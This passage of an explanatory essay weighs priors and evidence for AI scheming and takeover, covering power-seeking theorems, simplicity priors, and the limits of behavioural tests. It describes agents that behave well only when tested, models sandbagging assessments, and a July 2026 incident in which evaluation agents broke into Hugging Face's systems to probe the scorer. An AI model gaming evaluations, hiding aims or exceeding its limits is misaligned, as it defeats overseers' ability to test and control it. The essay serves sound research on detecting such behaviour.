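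A reader of the post objects that this makes little difference, because minds friendly to humans will be a tiny share of almost any space of possible minds unless someone deliberately gives them more weight. The post's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, and answers with an example from biology. Only a vanishing share of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution reliably produces legs because they are useful. The reader is right that a friendly AI would need an explanation, but a selection process can be that explanation. The author accepts that counts are some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how developers train systems.

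Some philosophers defend the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to variables that explain the others. If an AI has a distinct goal that causes its behaviour, this rule would allow a forecaster to count goals but not behaviours. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whose essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* attacks both of Carlsmith's arguments, doubt that AI systems will have such goals. They expect networks to learn many habits triggered by different situations, which people then summarise as a "goal". A separate part of the network that could hold any goal would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep information that is useless for its present task. But people sometimes act on explicit goals, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there, and a capable planning system might too.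 Huemer's rule therefore helps only once someone has established how the system works inside.

### The overfitting parody and the restaurant reply

Belrose and Pope also parody the counting argument. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by the logic of the counting argument, training should almost always produce a network that overfits.

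Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets the 992 right can give any answer to the rest, and the share of such functions that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet the trained network did generalise to new problems, even though networks are able to overfit. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to do badly on new examples. These "poisoned" versions were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network that scored 98.5%.

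Several readers replied that the parody should count settings of the network's weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones do, so someone who counts settings should expect networks to generalise. Another reader asked what the counting then contributes. Counting works for lottery tickets because every ticket has the same chance of winning. When some possibilities are much more probable than others, the answer depends on those probabilities, and a forecaster needs some basis for assigning them.

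Carlsmith gives the analogy of Bob, who went out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If those are the only cuisines and he was equally likely to choose any restaurant, there is a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and someone who doesn't know his tastes might move towards 50%. Carlsmith extends the story to answer the parody. The town also has many more cinemas than golf courses, and Bob went golfing. That shows he likes golf, but it is little evidence of where he eats. Similarly, the fact that training avoids overfitting is little evidence about scheming, unless whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming.

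The parody defeats the strict argument by showing a case where the count was overwhelming and the prediction was wrong. It does much less to support Belrose and Pope's own conclusion that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, because removing a reason for a high probability does not justify a low one. They briefly give other reasons, including that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which could not easily carry out the long chains of reasoning that scheming needs. This argument is weaker now that many models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They also say training favours functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to react sharply to subtle signs that it could escape.

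In his reply, Carlsmith still treats scheming as a serious possibility but does not specify how likely it is, since substantial weight could mean 5% or 50%. Taken at face value, his odds are 333 times Belrose and Pope's. Some of that gap may arise because his estimate is conditional on what the model is like, while theirs is not.

### Power-seeking when the goal is unknown

A forecaster who cannot predict an AI's goal might still predict its behaviour, if most goals lead to the same behaviour. Money, computing power and not being switched off would help with a great many goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) credits a leading statement of it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

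A claim about what most goals favour can sometimes be proved by counting, as in this invented example. An agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them, and the agent does best by staying on in the other 18. Staying on is therefore optimal for 75% of the assignments, whatever the four rewards are.

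Turner and his co-authors proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They take any reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each state of the agent's world, and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If the environment has certain symmetries, seeking power is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises that to at least three-quarters in one toy environment. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately. Similarly, in the invented example, if an agent that stays on has 999,999 outcomes available, being switched off is best for one assignment in a million.

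The theorem holds for any starting reward function, but using it to forecast still requires an assumption about goals, because "most" gives every shuffled version of that function equal weight. Developers do not choose rewards by shuffling. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that training makes accepting switch-off the agent's highest-reward outcome, and a 20% chance that it produces a random shuffle. With three other outcomes, the chance that the agent prefers to stay on is 20% of 75%, or 15%. With 999,999 others, it is almost exactly 20%. Adding nearly a million outcomes therefore raises the forecast by only about five percentage points, whereas halving the 20% chance of a random shuffle would halve the forecast. The forecaster cannot get that 20% from the theorem. The theorem also describes optimal behaviour, and a trained network may be far from optimal.

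J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts with an agent whose desires are drawn at random, and uses decision theory to work out which choices become more likely. He finds a tendency to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that the tendencies he does find give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. So even among people who assume random goals, the forecast depends on which kind of power-seeking they mean.

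Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may have limited use for prediction. Without knowing something about an agent's final goals, we cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, control of a newspaper is more useful to an agent that needs to persuade people, while control of a power station is more useful to one that needs electricity. This matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would give it both, so Tarsney thinks convergence is more predictive for such agents. Convergence is therefore more useful for forecasting a takeover by a very capable system than what a coding agent will do this year.

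The arguments so far concern whether power would help an agent reach its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that an agent may not pursue power even if it would help, because agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the others for one. Suppose an agent values the extra resources from a takeover at 10 and the harm to people at −30. It would decline to take over, even though power would help with its resource goal. To predict catastrophe, a forecaster also has to show that the agent would care little enough about the consequences to accept disempowering humanity. Drawing goals at random gives no special place to concern for people, so the strength of this objection also depends on what training makes likely.

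### The Solomonoff prior

If treating all possibilities equally gives no unique answer, a forecaster could give simpler ones more weight. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a precise way to do this for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. It uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer, given the right instructions. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, writes the prior probability of a sequence x on a machine U as a sum:

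P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of s), over programs s whose output on U begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that only add digits to one already included, to avoid counting anything twice. Equivalently, P(x) is the chance that the machine's output begins with x when its program is chosen by coin flips. A particular 20-bit program has about a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, and a particular 30-bit program is about a thousand times less likely.

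The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. It depends on the machine that runs the program, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that the values of K(x) on U and V differ by at most c. The constant allows for the length of an interpreter, which can be added to the front of a program for one machine so that it runs on the other.

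The constant can matter a great deal for a prior, though advocates often treat it as unimportant. Suppose translating between two languages takes 10 bits, and the honest hypothesis is the same length in both, but the scheming hypothesis is 10 bits shorter in one of them. The odds of scheming then differ by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the odds are even in the language with the longer description, the probability of scheming is 99.9% in the other. In the worst case, the two hypotheses shift by 10 bits in opposite directions and the odds differ by a factor of about a million. A much smaller shift is enough to create an ordinary disagreement. Five bits, less than it takes to store one letter of plain text, would move the calm forecaster from 1% to about 24%, and would also change any overall probability of catastrophe that uses this prior.

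According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the theorem guarantees that if two machines are fixed first, the complexities per digit they assign to a sequence converge as the sequence gets longer. But if the sequence is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards, the two complexities can differ by any amount. A forecaster asking about scheming is in the second position, because the hypothesis is already specified and nobody has agreed on a machine.

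A bad choice of universal machine can have extreme results. Young reports that Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that, for any policy in any environment, some universal machine makes that policy optimal under Solomonoff's method. Someone could therefore find a machine to justify whatever they already wanted to do. There might be a good argument that one machine is the most natural, but Sterkenburg points out that the argument would have to come from outside the theory, which gives no reason to prefer one machine over another.

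No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so any practical version is an approximation. Requiring a prediction method to approximate the prior doesn't narrow the choice of methods, because by Sterkenburg's argument every method that a computer can run counts as an approximation of the prior for some choice of machine.

### Whether schemers are simpler

Even with an agreed language, it is unclear whether simplicity favours schemers or honest models. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while an honest model needs the goal its developer intended. Carlsmith thinks this gives schemers a real but small advantage. Any capable model will already understand concepts such as honesty, so having honesty as a goal requires only a pointer to that concept. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a thousand trillion, it needs at most 50 bits on average to point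 to one. At one bit per weight, that is 50 weights out of perhaps a trillion.

A schemer has to do extra reasoning, though, such as working out that it should behave well for now. If this takes ten of the 10,000 steps a network can perform in sequence, it uses 0.1% of them. Carlsmith compares this with a cautious estimate that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of the network's weights. On these figures, the schemer's extra reasoning uses a thousand times as large a share of the network's resources as its simpler goal saves. He calls this a toy calculation of unclear relevance to real systems.

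The calculation also depends on treating simplicity as a saving of resources. On that treatment, a goal that takes 50 fewer bits to specify saves only a negligible share of a large network's capacity. Under a Solomonoff-style prior, the same goal is 2⁵⁰ times as probable, or about a thousand trillion times. Deciding which treatment is closer to what gradient descent does requires evidence about training, because both are consistent with calling a goal "simple".

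### Mixing over all machines

If nobody can justify choosing one universal machine, a natural alternative is to try using them all. Young does this with a hyperprior, meaning a prior over priors, that gives some weight to each machine's Solomonoff prior. The forecast is the weighted average.

Mixing over all universal machines replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights. Young proves that the resulting priors are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors, so every mixture gives the same prior as some single machine, and vice versa. He says that his method depends on the hyperprior, which sets the weights, just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. If scheming has a probability of 1% under one machine and 25% under another, equal weights produce 13%, while weights of nine to one in favour of the first produce 3.4%.

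Mixing helps when there is a suitable dataset, because the weights can then shift towards the machines that predict it well. Young shows that the total excess error in bits is less than −log₂ of the weight the hyperprior gave to the process that generated the data. If that weight was 1 in 1,024, the total is less than 10 bits, which over 1,000 sequences averages less than 0.01 bits per sequence. Without a record of which advanced models have schemed, a forecaster asking about scheming keeps the initial weights.

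### Measuring the bias of training

The choice of language would matter less if researchers could measure what training favours. The most direct method is to train thousands of networks from different random starting points and count how often each kind of behaviour appears. This is practical for small networks, but a developer cannot afford to train a frontier model thousands of times, and would also need a reliable way to recognise a schemer.

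Measuring volume could avoid the repetition. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and each kind of behaviour takes up some region of that space. Suppose honest networks that pass training fill a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space, and schemers that pass fill 2⁻¹¹⁰. Picking weights at random and keeping only the networks that pass would then give about 1,000 honest networks for every schemer. The prior now depends on the network's design instead of the description language, and the design is a fact about the system that researchers can examine.

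Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work Sterkenburg describes, measured a prior of this kind in fully connected networks, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They studied Boolean functions, which turn a set of yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers set the weights at random and recorded which functions the networks computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability roughly followed 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity as estimated by a standard compression method. The results changed little when the researchers drew the weights from other distributions or used other measures of complexity.

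The experiment shows a strong preference for simplicity before any training. To predict what training produces, a forecaster must also assume that gradient descent picks among the networks that fit the data roughly as a random draw would. Carlsmith mentions earlier work by Mingard and colleagues that supports this assumption, but says he has not looked into it in depth. Sterkenburg finds the result of the experiment interesting and possibly significant, but warns against treating it as a measurement of the one true simplicity prior. It shows that certain networks have a bias resembling a particular compression method, and researchers would still have to ask which kinds of data that bias suits.

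In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose took trained image classifiers and small language models and estimated how much of the weight space around each one behaves similarly. Networks that overfit occupied smaller neighbourhoods than networks that generalised, which could explain why ordinary training avoided the poisoned classifiers. The neighbourhood also shrank as a language model trained, which is consistent with its behaviour becoming more complex.

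Experiments with simple agents suggest that training may favour some goals as well as some functions. A reader's comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. A vast number of strange goals also fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. Another reader replied that such an agent is far too limited to scheme. For a system that can scheme, every goal fits the training data, because pretending to be honest serves all of them, so a few extra examples might not have the same effect.

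These measurements are still far from providing a prior for a frontier model. Researchers can list a small Boolean function's output for every input and compress the list, but nobody can do that for a language model. Developers also fine-tune frontier models from weights already shaped by earlier training, so the relevant volumes are those reachable from that starting point, not shares of the whole space. Even an accurate local estimate covers only the region around one network. A developer could deliberately train a scheming model and measure the volume around it, but schemers with other goals might occupy many other regions. Schemers' share of the total volume would remain unknown until someone could identify those regions and add them up.

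## Checking whether the evidence can decide between the priors

Past cases, counts of goals and measures of simplicity can leave a forecaster with several defensible priors for scheming, from 0.1% to 25% or more. Before arguing about which is right, he can check whether obtainable evidence would make the choice unimportant. He takes two hypotheses at a time, lists the observations somebody could make before the decision is due, and estimates the likelihood ratio for each observation.

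How far the odds need to move depends on the decision. Suppose a company will release a system only when every member of its safety board puts the probability of scheming below 1%, and the most worried member starts at 25%. Her odds have to fall from 1:3 to below 1:99, a factor of more than 33. If a scheming system would fail 2% of the company's tests and an honest one 0.1%, each pass multiplies the odds of scheming by about 0.98, and 183 independent passes are enough. If a scheming system would also fail 0.1%, passes don't change the odds, however many there are. The board can do this calculation before anyone runs a test, though it still has to estimate how often a scheming system would fail.

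Fitting all the evidence so far is not enough to establish a hypothesis, because a rival may fit just as well, a point Manski quotes from John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic*. Scientists often choose the simpler of such hypotheses, but Manski knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He notes that the economist Milton Friedman, who advised choosing one hypothesis, never considered reporting what each plausible hypothesis predicts.

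### Two description languages

E. G. Blee-Goldman's 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that the available evidence cannot settle the probability of an event like AI catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if, given the evidence, it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks. It compares a framework to a programming language, in which some explanations are short and others long. Its example is a dispute between the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared AGI to an incoming asteroid, and Nick Bostrom, who compared developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If shorter explanations get more prior weight, as they do under the Solomonoff prior, catastrophe could start with most of the weight in one language and little in the other.

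The essay's main theorem concerns how the choice of language affects the total probability of catastrophe. Suppose one cluster of models gives catastrophe an 80% chance, another gives it 1%, and the evidence fits both equally well. In language A, the high-risk cluster is 3 bits shorter, which makes it 2³ = 8 times as probable as the low-risk one. The total is then 8/9 of 80% plus 1/9 of 1%, or about 71%. In language B, the low-risk cluster is 3 bits shorter, and the total is about 10%.

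| Advantage, reversed between the languages | Total risk in language A | Total risk in language B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 1 bit | 54% | 27% |
| 3 bits | 71% | 10% |
| 10 bits | 79.9% | 1.1% |

For an advantage of b bits, the gap between the totals is

(high risk − low risk) × (2ᵇ − 1)/(2ᵇ + 1)

so it approaches the full 79 points quickly.

Models that predict moderate risk could narrow the gap between the two languages' totals. Blee-Goldman argues that changing the language shifts the weight on these models too, but the theorem assumes that the high-risk and low-risk clusters hold nearly all the weight. If models with a 20% risk instead hold half the weight in both languages, the totals become 46% and 15%, and the gap halves. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much weight both sides give to models that are about equally simple in either language.

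The essay also doesn't measure how many bits separate any real pair of frameworks. The invariance theorem limits the difference for two fixed languages, but Sterkenburg points out that the bound falls well short of showing that two universal priors make the same predictions. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are also an awkward example because, as Blee-Goldman acknowledges in a footnote, Bostrom works through catastrophe probabilities from 1% to 99% without defending a low one. They therefore disagree mainly about how to frame the decision.

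The arithmetic is right if its assumptions hold. Manski calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes", and 71% and 10% would be a clear case. But the gap lasts only while the evidence fits both clusters about equally well. An observation 1,000 times more probable under the low-risk cluster than under the other would reduce the totals to 1.6% and 1.0%.

### A thousand quiet years

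Blee-Goldman claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the priors. This is false for some pairs of hypotheses. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI has a constant 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 0.01%. The probability of a thousand years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, if the first forecaster is right, and 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, if the second is. The likelihood ratio is about 21,000 in favour of the lower rate. Someone who had been 99% sure of the higher rate would end up more than 99% sure of the lower one.

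A single quiet year has a ratio of only 1.01, but the ratios multiply over successive years. This doesn't help test the hypothesis, mentioned earlier, that AI is safe only until it passes some level of capability. Below that level, quiet years have a probability of 1 whether or not there is danger beyond it, so the ratio stays at 1 however many quiet years there are.

| Quiet years | Constant hazard of 0.01% against 1% | No danger ever against danger only past a level not yet reached |
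|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 70 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 300 | 20 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 1 |

The right-hand column stays at 1 only if AI remains below the dangerous level throughout. If AI passed that level after thirty years and the hazard then became 1% a year, the remaining 970 years without a catastrophe would favour the "no danger" hypothesis by about 17,000 to 1. Other hypotheses put all the danger in the moment AI crosses that level. If the crossing has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and later years have no risk, surviving the whole millennium only halves the odds of that hypothesis relative to the hypothesis that AI is always safe.

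So the claim holds only for some hypotheses about AI, and a forecaster has to say which ones he is comparing. Blee-Goldman's practical conclusion is harder to dispute. A government that must decide within ten years can get a likelihood ratio of at most 1.1 from quiet years, even if the hazard is constant.

The anthropic shadow described earlier is a further difficulty for estimating extinction risk. Several authors have claimed that it biases estimates based on the historical record. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues against that claim. If Thomas is right, the selection effect gives no reason to discount the ratio of 21,000. The difficulty doesn't arise for a takeover that leaves people alive to record it.

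### When one event moves forecasters apart

Two forecasters can also both update substantially on the same evidence, but in opposite directions. For example, both might start with a 20% probability of catastrophe before learning of the hypothetical model, discussed earlier, that finds many unknown software flaws. One thinks catastrophes mostly happen when AI capabilities visibly advance faster than people's ability to control them, so he expects a scare like this in 60% of the futures that end badly and 30% of those that end well. His likelihood ratio is 2, and his probability rises to 33%. The other thinks catastrophes mostly happen when the danger stays hidden until it is too late, and that early scares lead to regulation. She expects such a scare in 30% of the futures that end badly and 60% of those that end well, so her probability falls to 11%.

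The two forecasters may agree completely about how likely the scare is under each detailed story. But they weight the stories differently, and this is enough to make them update in opposite directions.

Blee-Goldman models the long-run effect as a random walk, in which each observation widens or narrows the gap between the forecasters' log-odds by a limited amount. In a simple version, the gap starts at 6 bits, as it would between odds of 8 to 1 and 1 to 8, and each observation changes it by a tenth of a bit. If every observation narrows the gap, it closes after 60 observations. If 40% of them widen it, it takes 300 on average to close, and if 49% do, it takes 3,000. If 60% widen it, the chance that it ever closes is about 1 in 37 billion.

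These figures assume that the share of gap-widening evidence is fixed, and the essay gives no estimate of it. The share could easily change, because the two forecasters disagree about whether scares lead to regulation, and after a few scares they will have seen whether regulation followed. Blee-Goldman also cites Nielsen and Stewart's proof that rational people can polarise for ever on the same endless evidence if each gives zero probability to something the other thinks possible. That condition is much stronger than finding the other person's story unlikely.

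A reader of the essay objects that an ideal reasoner could settle the question today. He imagines a planet that no meteor has ever hit. If its inhabitants saw one the size of the Moon approaching, they could use physics and geology to predict the result. He thinks ordinary facts about algorithms, economics and politics likewise contain more than enough evidence about AI, and that a reasoner with unlimited patience could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence.

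Blee-Goldman agrees about the meteor because its mechanics are not in dispute. People do dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. If the hypotheses "doom through deception" and "safety through institutions" both predict today's world perfectly, a reasoner with unlimited computing power could calculate its prior exactly but would still lack the observations needed to decide between them.

The reply works only if both hypotheses, when fully worked out, fit today's facts equally well, and Blee-Goldman assumes that they do. People who argue about AI risk usually rely on claims about how training works or how companies compete, and anyone can check some of those claims. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from unfinished reasoning, which further argument could reduce without new data. The million simulations are less convincing, because the reasoner could run them only if it already knew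 the relevant laws and starting conditions.

### What passing a test leaves open

The most readily available evidence about scheming is behaviour in tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on information correlated with the testing procedure. A system can meet this definition by responding to a standard opening instruction or an unusual mix of questions, even if it doesn't understand that it is in a test.

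His theorem rests on the same assumptions as the earlier one on behavioural tests. It shows that test results cannot distinguish between hypotheses that imply the same behaviour in every tested situation. A perfect record therefore only narrows the possibilities to policies that would have passed every test, and the evaluator still needs a prior to judge how much of that class is safe.

A clean test record can raise both the probability that a system is safe and the probability that it behaves well only in tests. Suppose an evaluator assigns 60% to the system being safe everywhere, 10% to its behaving well only in tests, and 30% to its misbehaving openly. The system then passes so many tests that open misbehaviour is no longer credible. The other two probabilities keep their ratio of 6 to 1 and rise to about 86% and 14%.

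Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulation in which agents cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava regardless. The other takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

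Those 100,000 test episodes provide almost no evidence about which agent is being tested. But one failure in deployment is about 2,000 times more probable from the shortcut-taker, enough to raise a 1% prior that the agent is the shortcut-taker to 95%. Ten successes in deployment would lower a 25% prior to about 1 in 2,200. A scheming system might be much harder to catch than the shortcut-taker, since it could behave well in deployment for years while waiting for an opportunity worth taking.

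A failure outside the test also has more than one possible explanation. Santos-Grueiro includes a fragile agent that needs the guardrails to find its way and blunders without them, whereas the shortcut-taker changes its behaviour to serve a different objective. Removing the guardrails makes both agents fail, so a forecaster interested in scheming cannot tell from that failure alone which one he has found.

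The theorem doesn't show that real systems behave like this. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to follow different harmless policies depending on whether a cue marked a test. This shows that such systems can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. He also cites earlier work reporting that language models adapt to assessment settings, sometimes by underperforming. To use such findings, a forecaster needs to distinguish how well a model can recognise tests from how much it changes its behaviour when it recognises one.

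The two quantities are related by a bound:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference in any action's probability between testing and deployment, and I is the mutual information between the cues and the setting, which measures how much the cues reveal about whether the system is being tested. The bound assumes that testing and deployment are equally likely beforehand and that the system learns about its setting only through these cues. If the system has a single yes-or-no cue that is right 55% of the time, V is at most about ten percentage points. If the cue is right 99% of the time, the bound is over 100 points, so it doesn't restrict V.

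Hiding the signs of a test therefore helps, but it helps less when the feared action is rare. We can guarantee that the rate of a catastrophic action is no more than one in a million higher in deployment than in tests only if the cue correctly distinguishes the two at most 50.00005% of the time. Telling that accuracy from a coin flip would take about a trillion trials. The bound is only an upper limit, so a model that recognises most tests may still behave the same way in both.

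### Inferring goals from behaviour

Older results show that behaviour may not reveal an agent's goals even when the agent isn't adapting to a test. Someone who loses every chess game may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. For example, a program that picks the option with the highest score makes the same choices as one that reverses the sign of every score and picks the lowest. The two programs have opposite "goals", but the second needs only a few extra bits of instructions, so a simplicity prior favours the first only slightly.

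*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that infer a reward function from data such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between courses of action. Several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data, so the reward is partially identified in the same sense as the misconduct rate in the audit with unreadable logs. The paper also analyses how this ambiguity affects later uses of the inferred reward. Some ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. Other ambiguity can start to matter when circumstances change. If a delivery robot always takes the shortest route, which saves both time and battery, its owner doesn't need to know which of these it values. The owner does need to know if a faster road opens over a steep hill,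 because taking it would save time but use more battery.

The owner could open that road on purpose and watch. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report that experiments of this kind can in principle identify an agent's goal. The experimenter must be able to design the environments and observe everything, and the agent must maximise its utility perfectly and carry its goal over to every new environment. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

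Experiments with the language model GPT-OSS-20B show one of the difficulties. The model had to reach a goal square on a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only these moves could conclude that the model valued keys, had learned a habit of collecting them, or had misunderstood the task. Each explanation predicts different behaviour in a new setting.

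### Evidence from inside the system

Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with probes, which are small models trained to read specific information from a network. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with what the probes recovered. The model's activity contained more information about the layout and longer plans before it reasoned about its move, and more about the next action afterwards.

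Evidence of this kind could separate hypotheses that predict the same behaviour in tests. Suppose a probe for hidden aims responds to 60% of scheming systems and 5% of honest ones. A response then has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the calm forecaster's probability of scheming from 1% to 11% and the worried forecaster's from 25% to 80%. If the probe instead responds to 50% of honest systems, the ratio is only 1.2 and neither forecaster should change their estimate much.

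Those error rates are hard to estimate. On the grid, researchers could check the probe against the goal's known location, but they have no known schemers on which to check a probe for hidden aims. Any they trained deliberately might not resemble those that ordinary training would produce. Santos-Grueiro also considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than to a habit confined to tests. So although interpretability offers a possible way around his theorem, forecasters can't yet assign a reliable likelihood ratio to its findings.

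### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. In METR's view, the main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

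The incident clearly counts against the hypothesis that such agents reliably stay within their limits. Whether it counts for or against scheming depends on what a schemer would have done. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of such an incident | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stay within their limits | 60% | 1% | 8% |
| Agents pursue a good score and ignore limits | 30% | 20% | 79% |
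| Agents scheme in order to pursue later aims | 10% | 10% | 13% |

With these figures, scheming becomes slightly more likely. But a patient schemer has good reason to avoid a conspicuous break-in during an evaluation. Someone who therefore puts the chance of the incident under scheming at 2% would lower the probability of scheming from 10% to 3%. Both estimates are defensible, and after the event it is easy to pick the one that suits one's prior. The number of agents doesn't settle the question either, because the 700 participants were exchanging messages and so provide far fewer than 700 independent observations.

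Forecasters also have to consider how people respond to incidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The forum post *My p(doom) is 17.42* treats the recent loss-of-control incidents collectively as partly good news because, in its view, the reaction from laboratories and officials has disproved the idea that warnings would go unheeded or come too late. It still expects that developers would probably fail to stop a rogue superintelligence in time. One person's reaction can't show whether forecasters in general moved in the same direction. That would require comparable forecasts from the same people before and after the incident.

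Asking forecasters about AI systems and institutions separately would also help. Suppose two forecasters each start with a 20% chance that an AI system attempts a takeover and a 50% chance that institutions fail to stop it, which gives a 10% chance of a successful takeover. After an incident, one forecaster moves to 30% and 45%, which raises his chance of a successful takeover to 13.5%. The other moves to 24% and 30%, which lowers hers to 7.2%. They agree that the systems look more dangerous and the institutions more alert, and disagree only about which changed more.

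## Computing bounds from test runs when only part of the prior is justified

When a forecaster can run repeated tests on an AI system, for example to estimate how often a coding agent tampers with its logs, he can keep every prior he has no grounds to exclude instead of choosing one. He then updates them all on the same runs and reports the range of answers. How narrow that range becomes depends partly on how much of the prior he can justify before testing.

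### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that a forecaster treats as admissible. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the largest. When evidence comes in, the forecaster updates every distribution by Bayes' rule and then recalculates the lower and upper probabilities.

Suppose the set contains every prior for scheming between 1% and 25%. A warning sign that is ten times as probable from a scheming system as from an honest one moves the range to 9–77%. A reassuring result that is one tenth as probable from a scheming system as from an honest one would instead move the original range to 0.1–3%. The forecaster only has to update the two endpoints, because Bayes' rule keeps the priors in the same order. He doesn't average the priors, because he has no basis for weighting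 them.

A credal set can also come from an incomplete opinion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an assessor who states probabilities only for those ranges of the failure rate where he has strong evidence. His credal set contains every distribution that agrees with those probabilities.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

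Laplace's rule of succession in effect adds two imaginary runs to the record. More generally, a forecaster can add s imaginary runs and assume the event happened in a share t of them. After k events in n real runs, the probability of the event in the next run is then (k + st)/(n + s).

The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley introduced in 1996, fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. The lower and upper probabilities for the next run are

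k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s)

Before any runs the range is 0 to 100%. Its width is s/(n + s), so it narrows as runs accumulate.

This removes one difficulty with Laplace's rule, under which listing ten kinds of takeover separately raised the estimate for next year from 1.4% to 12%. With s = 2, the range after seventy years without a takeover is 0 to 2.8%, however many kinds the forecaster lists. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, call this independence from the number of categories the embedding principle, and point out that a uniform prior violates it. The range still depends on the assumption that every year carries the same risk.

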